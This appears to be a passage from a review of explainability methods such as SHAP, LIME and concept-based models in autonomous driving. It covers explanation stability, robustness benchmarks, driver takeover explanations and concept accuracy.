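Wang and colleagues interpret the shifting scores as drivers becoming more certain about what the other vehicles will do. But SHAP explains the network, and a network can predict a car's position accurately without using the same information as the driver. The shifts could also reflect sampling error or a change in how the network makes its predictions. Repeated runs at each moment would help distinguish these two causes.

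Neither of the two measures shows whether successive explanations agree. Suppose the network relies on speed for half of the merges and on the distance to the vehicle behind for the other half, and at the next moment the two halves swap. The main reason has then changed for every car, but the first measure shows no change because the overall distribution is the same. The second measure is at its maximum because each explanation perfectly predicts the next.

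### Explaining how a car chooses its actions

Many experimental driving systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and is rewarded for good results. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes a study by Liessner and colleagues that used SHAP to show which inputs mattered to a learned speed controller. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) discusses another study, by Cui and colleagues, that used SHAP in simulated car-following. Showing which inputs a controller relies on helps with debugging, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are stable.

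A simple controller illustrates how an explanation of car-following can depend on the background data. Suppose the car's acceleration in metres per second squared is

$$a=0.1\,(\text{gap}-30)+0.5\,(\text{speed of car ahead}-\text{own speed})$$

The gap is 20 metres and the car ahead is 2 metres per second slower, so the controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The table shows the SHAP scores for two sets of background data, both with an average speed difference of zero.

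| Background data | Average gap | Average output | Score for gap | Score for speed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 m | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| City traffic | 15 m | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The short 20-metre gap accounts for half of the braking with the motorway data, but it gets a positive score with the city data because gaps in city traffic are usually shorter. Both explanations are exact, but a safety driver on a motorway would find the second one baffling and might suspect a fault in the controller.

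An explanation of one action may also miss what an investigator wants to know. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In its example, a car follows road signs through a city. The sign at the first junction may affect whether the car turns right but not the total distance it travels, so the sign gets credit in an explanation of behaviour but none in an explanation of distance.

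After a crash, an engineer might ask why the car changed lanes, while an investigator might ask whether the lane change contributed to the crash. Ordinary SHAP scores for the lane change address only the engineer's question. Explaining an outcome requires estimating what would have happened later if the car had chosen its action without certain information. This takes much more computation, although *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents an amortised explainer for it.

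A related objection in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) is that LIME and SHAP explain each decision separately, although a robot makes hundreds of connected decisions per second. A car may brake now because it moved into a faster lane ten seconds ago, but an explanation of the current output can only attribute the braking to the current inputs.

The closest thing to a systematic stability test of learned policies uses games instead of driving. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on four games whose inputs are tables of numbers. They measured input robustness as the largest relative change in the scores divided by the relative change in the input, so lower is better. The table shows the results for LIME and two versions of SHAP.

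| Game | Number of inputs | LIME | Deep SHAP | TabularSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty (basketball) | 520 | 1.90 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 34.1 | 21.1 | 30.7 |
| Flappy Bird | 12 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 11.4 |

LIME was less robust than both versions of SHAP in every game, and the least robust of all seven methods in the basketball game and Flappy Bird. The gap was small in Lunar Lander, where LIME was more robust than three of the other methods. The robustness measure exaggerates changes in unimportant features, because a score that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a 200% change. In the basketball game, LIME did best on two of the four measures of faithfulness despite its poor robustness.

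TabularSHAP first trains a set of decision trees to imitate the policy, then explains the trees with TreeSHAP. In the basketball game, it took 0.003 seconds per explanation on a desktop processor, compared with about 10 seconds for LIME. A car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 9 centimetres while TabularSHAP ran and about 300 metres while LIME ran. But TabularSHAP explains the trees rather than the policy itself, so its scores may be wrong wherever the two would choose different actions. In a car, they are most likely to disagree in rare situations, which are often the ones that need explaining.

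### Successive road frames

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much LIME or SHAP explanations change between successive road frames. The merging study compares SHAP scores over time, but it uses measured positions and speeds, not images. The measures in the heart ultrasound study would work on road video, but that study tested only Grad-CAM.

Road video would be a harder test than ultrasound in one respect, because the camera moves with the car. A car travelling at 30 metres per second advances one metre between frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. Nearby objects shift and grow in the image, so a heat map that stayed in the same place would soon highlight the wrong object. A useful test would track each pedestrian or vehicle through the video and compare its total attribution score from frame to frame, running the explanation method several times on each frame to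 measure sampling error.

A developer could run the computation overnight if nobody needs the result immediately. Ten seconds of video contain 300 frames, so explaining each frame ten times, with 1,000 queries per explanation, takes 3 million queries, or about four hours at 5 milliseconds each.

### Explanations for drivers during a takeover

Some automated cars hand control to a person in situations the car can't handle. Atakishiyev and colleagues divide this takeover into two steps. In the first, the car issues a request and the driver takes the wheel and pedals. In the second, the driver carries out the necessary manoeuvre. The takeover usually lasts only a few seconds.

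An explanation has to fit into the takeover time along with everything else the driver must do. If a takeover lasts four seconds and the explanation takes 3.9 seconds to compute, the driver has a tenth of a second to read it. Even a list of scores that appeared instantly could do harm by drawing the driver's eyes from the road. A short warning such as "lane markings unclear" would probably be more useful than six numbers, if it is correct.

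In *DriveBLIP2*, Ling, Wan and colleagues (2025) developed a system that produces explanations in words for drivers in critical situations. It first highlights the objects in a video frame that matter most to the driving decision, then uses a language model to describe them. The system scored better than earlier models on four measures that compare its sentences with reference explanations.

Those measures are weak evidence of whether a driver would react correctly. "Brake for the pedestrian on the left" and "brake for the pedestrian on the right" differ by one word, so a measure based on shared words would rate them as very similar, even though a driver who looked to the wrong side could miss the pedestrian.

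Testing LIME or SHAP for takeovers would require people in a driving simulator. Some would see the correct explanation, others would see a deliberately wrong one, as in the insulin study, and the rest would see only the request to take over. Drivers did not see the explanations in the studies of false messages, road images and merging described above, so those studies don't establish whether drivers would use them.

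Explanations can also go to a computer, which doesn't need time to read them. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used maps of a driving network's attention to predict 98% of driving failures, up to three seconds in advance. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres in three seconds, which could be enough for an automatic response or an early takeover request. *ThirdEye* did not use LIME or SHAP scores, and a monitor based on LIME would have to distinguish real warning signs from differences between random samples.

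### Models that predict through concepts

Another option is to have the model describe the situation in familiar terms before it makes a prediction. Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, built such a model to predict what a driver will do next. They labelled each of 1,568 video clips, 7 to 15 seconds long, with one of seven manoeuvres and reasons such as "nearing an intersection and traffic light is green".

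The model first gives each of 17 possible reasons, or concepts, a score. A linear layer then uses only those scores to predict the manoeuvre. With $c_j(x)$ as the score of concept $j$ for video $x$, and $w_{mj}$ as its weight for manoeuvre $m$, the score for the manoeuvre is

$$s_m(x)=b_m+\sum_{j=1}^{17}w_{mj}\,c_j(x)$$

where $b_m$ is a constant. As in the additive medical models, each contribution can be read directly from the sum.

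The version that predicted manoeuvres most accurately, at 74.8%, had no concept layer. The same type of network with concepts was only slightly less accurate, at 73.2%, but it identified the concepts correctly only 28% of the time. The best result for concepts was 31%, from another type of network. The explanation is therefore often wrong about the road even when the predicted manoeuvre is right.

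When Karuppasamy and colleagues removed the part of the training that rewards correct concepts, concept accuracy fell to zero, yet the model still predicted 72.1% of manoeuvres correctly. The 17 concept scores can evidently carry useful information unrelated to their labels. For example, a high score for "traffic light is green" may help the model predict that the driver will go straight on, even if the score responds to something else in the video.

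*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* argues that a system should produce its action and a verbal reason in the same pass, to avoid mismatches between them. That would remove the delay and ensure that the explanation did not come from an outdated version of the model. The reason could still be false. A developer could check it by changing the feature it mentions, such as by turning a green light red in the video, and seeing whether the predicted action changes.
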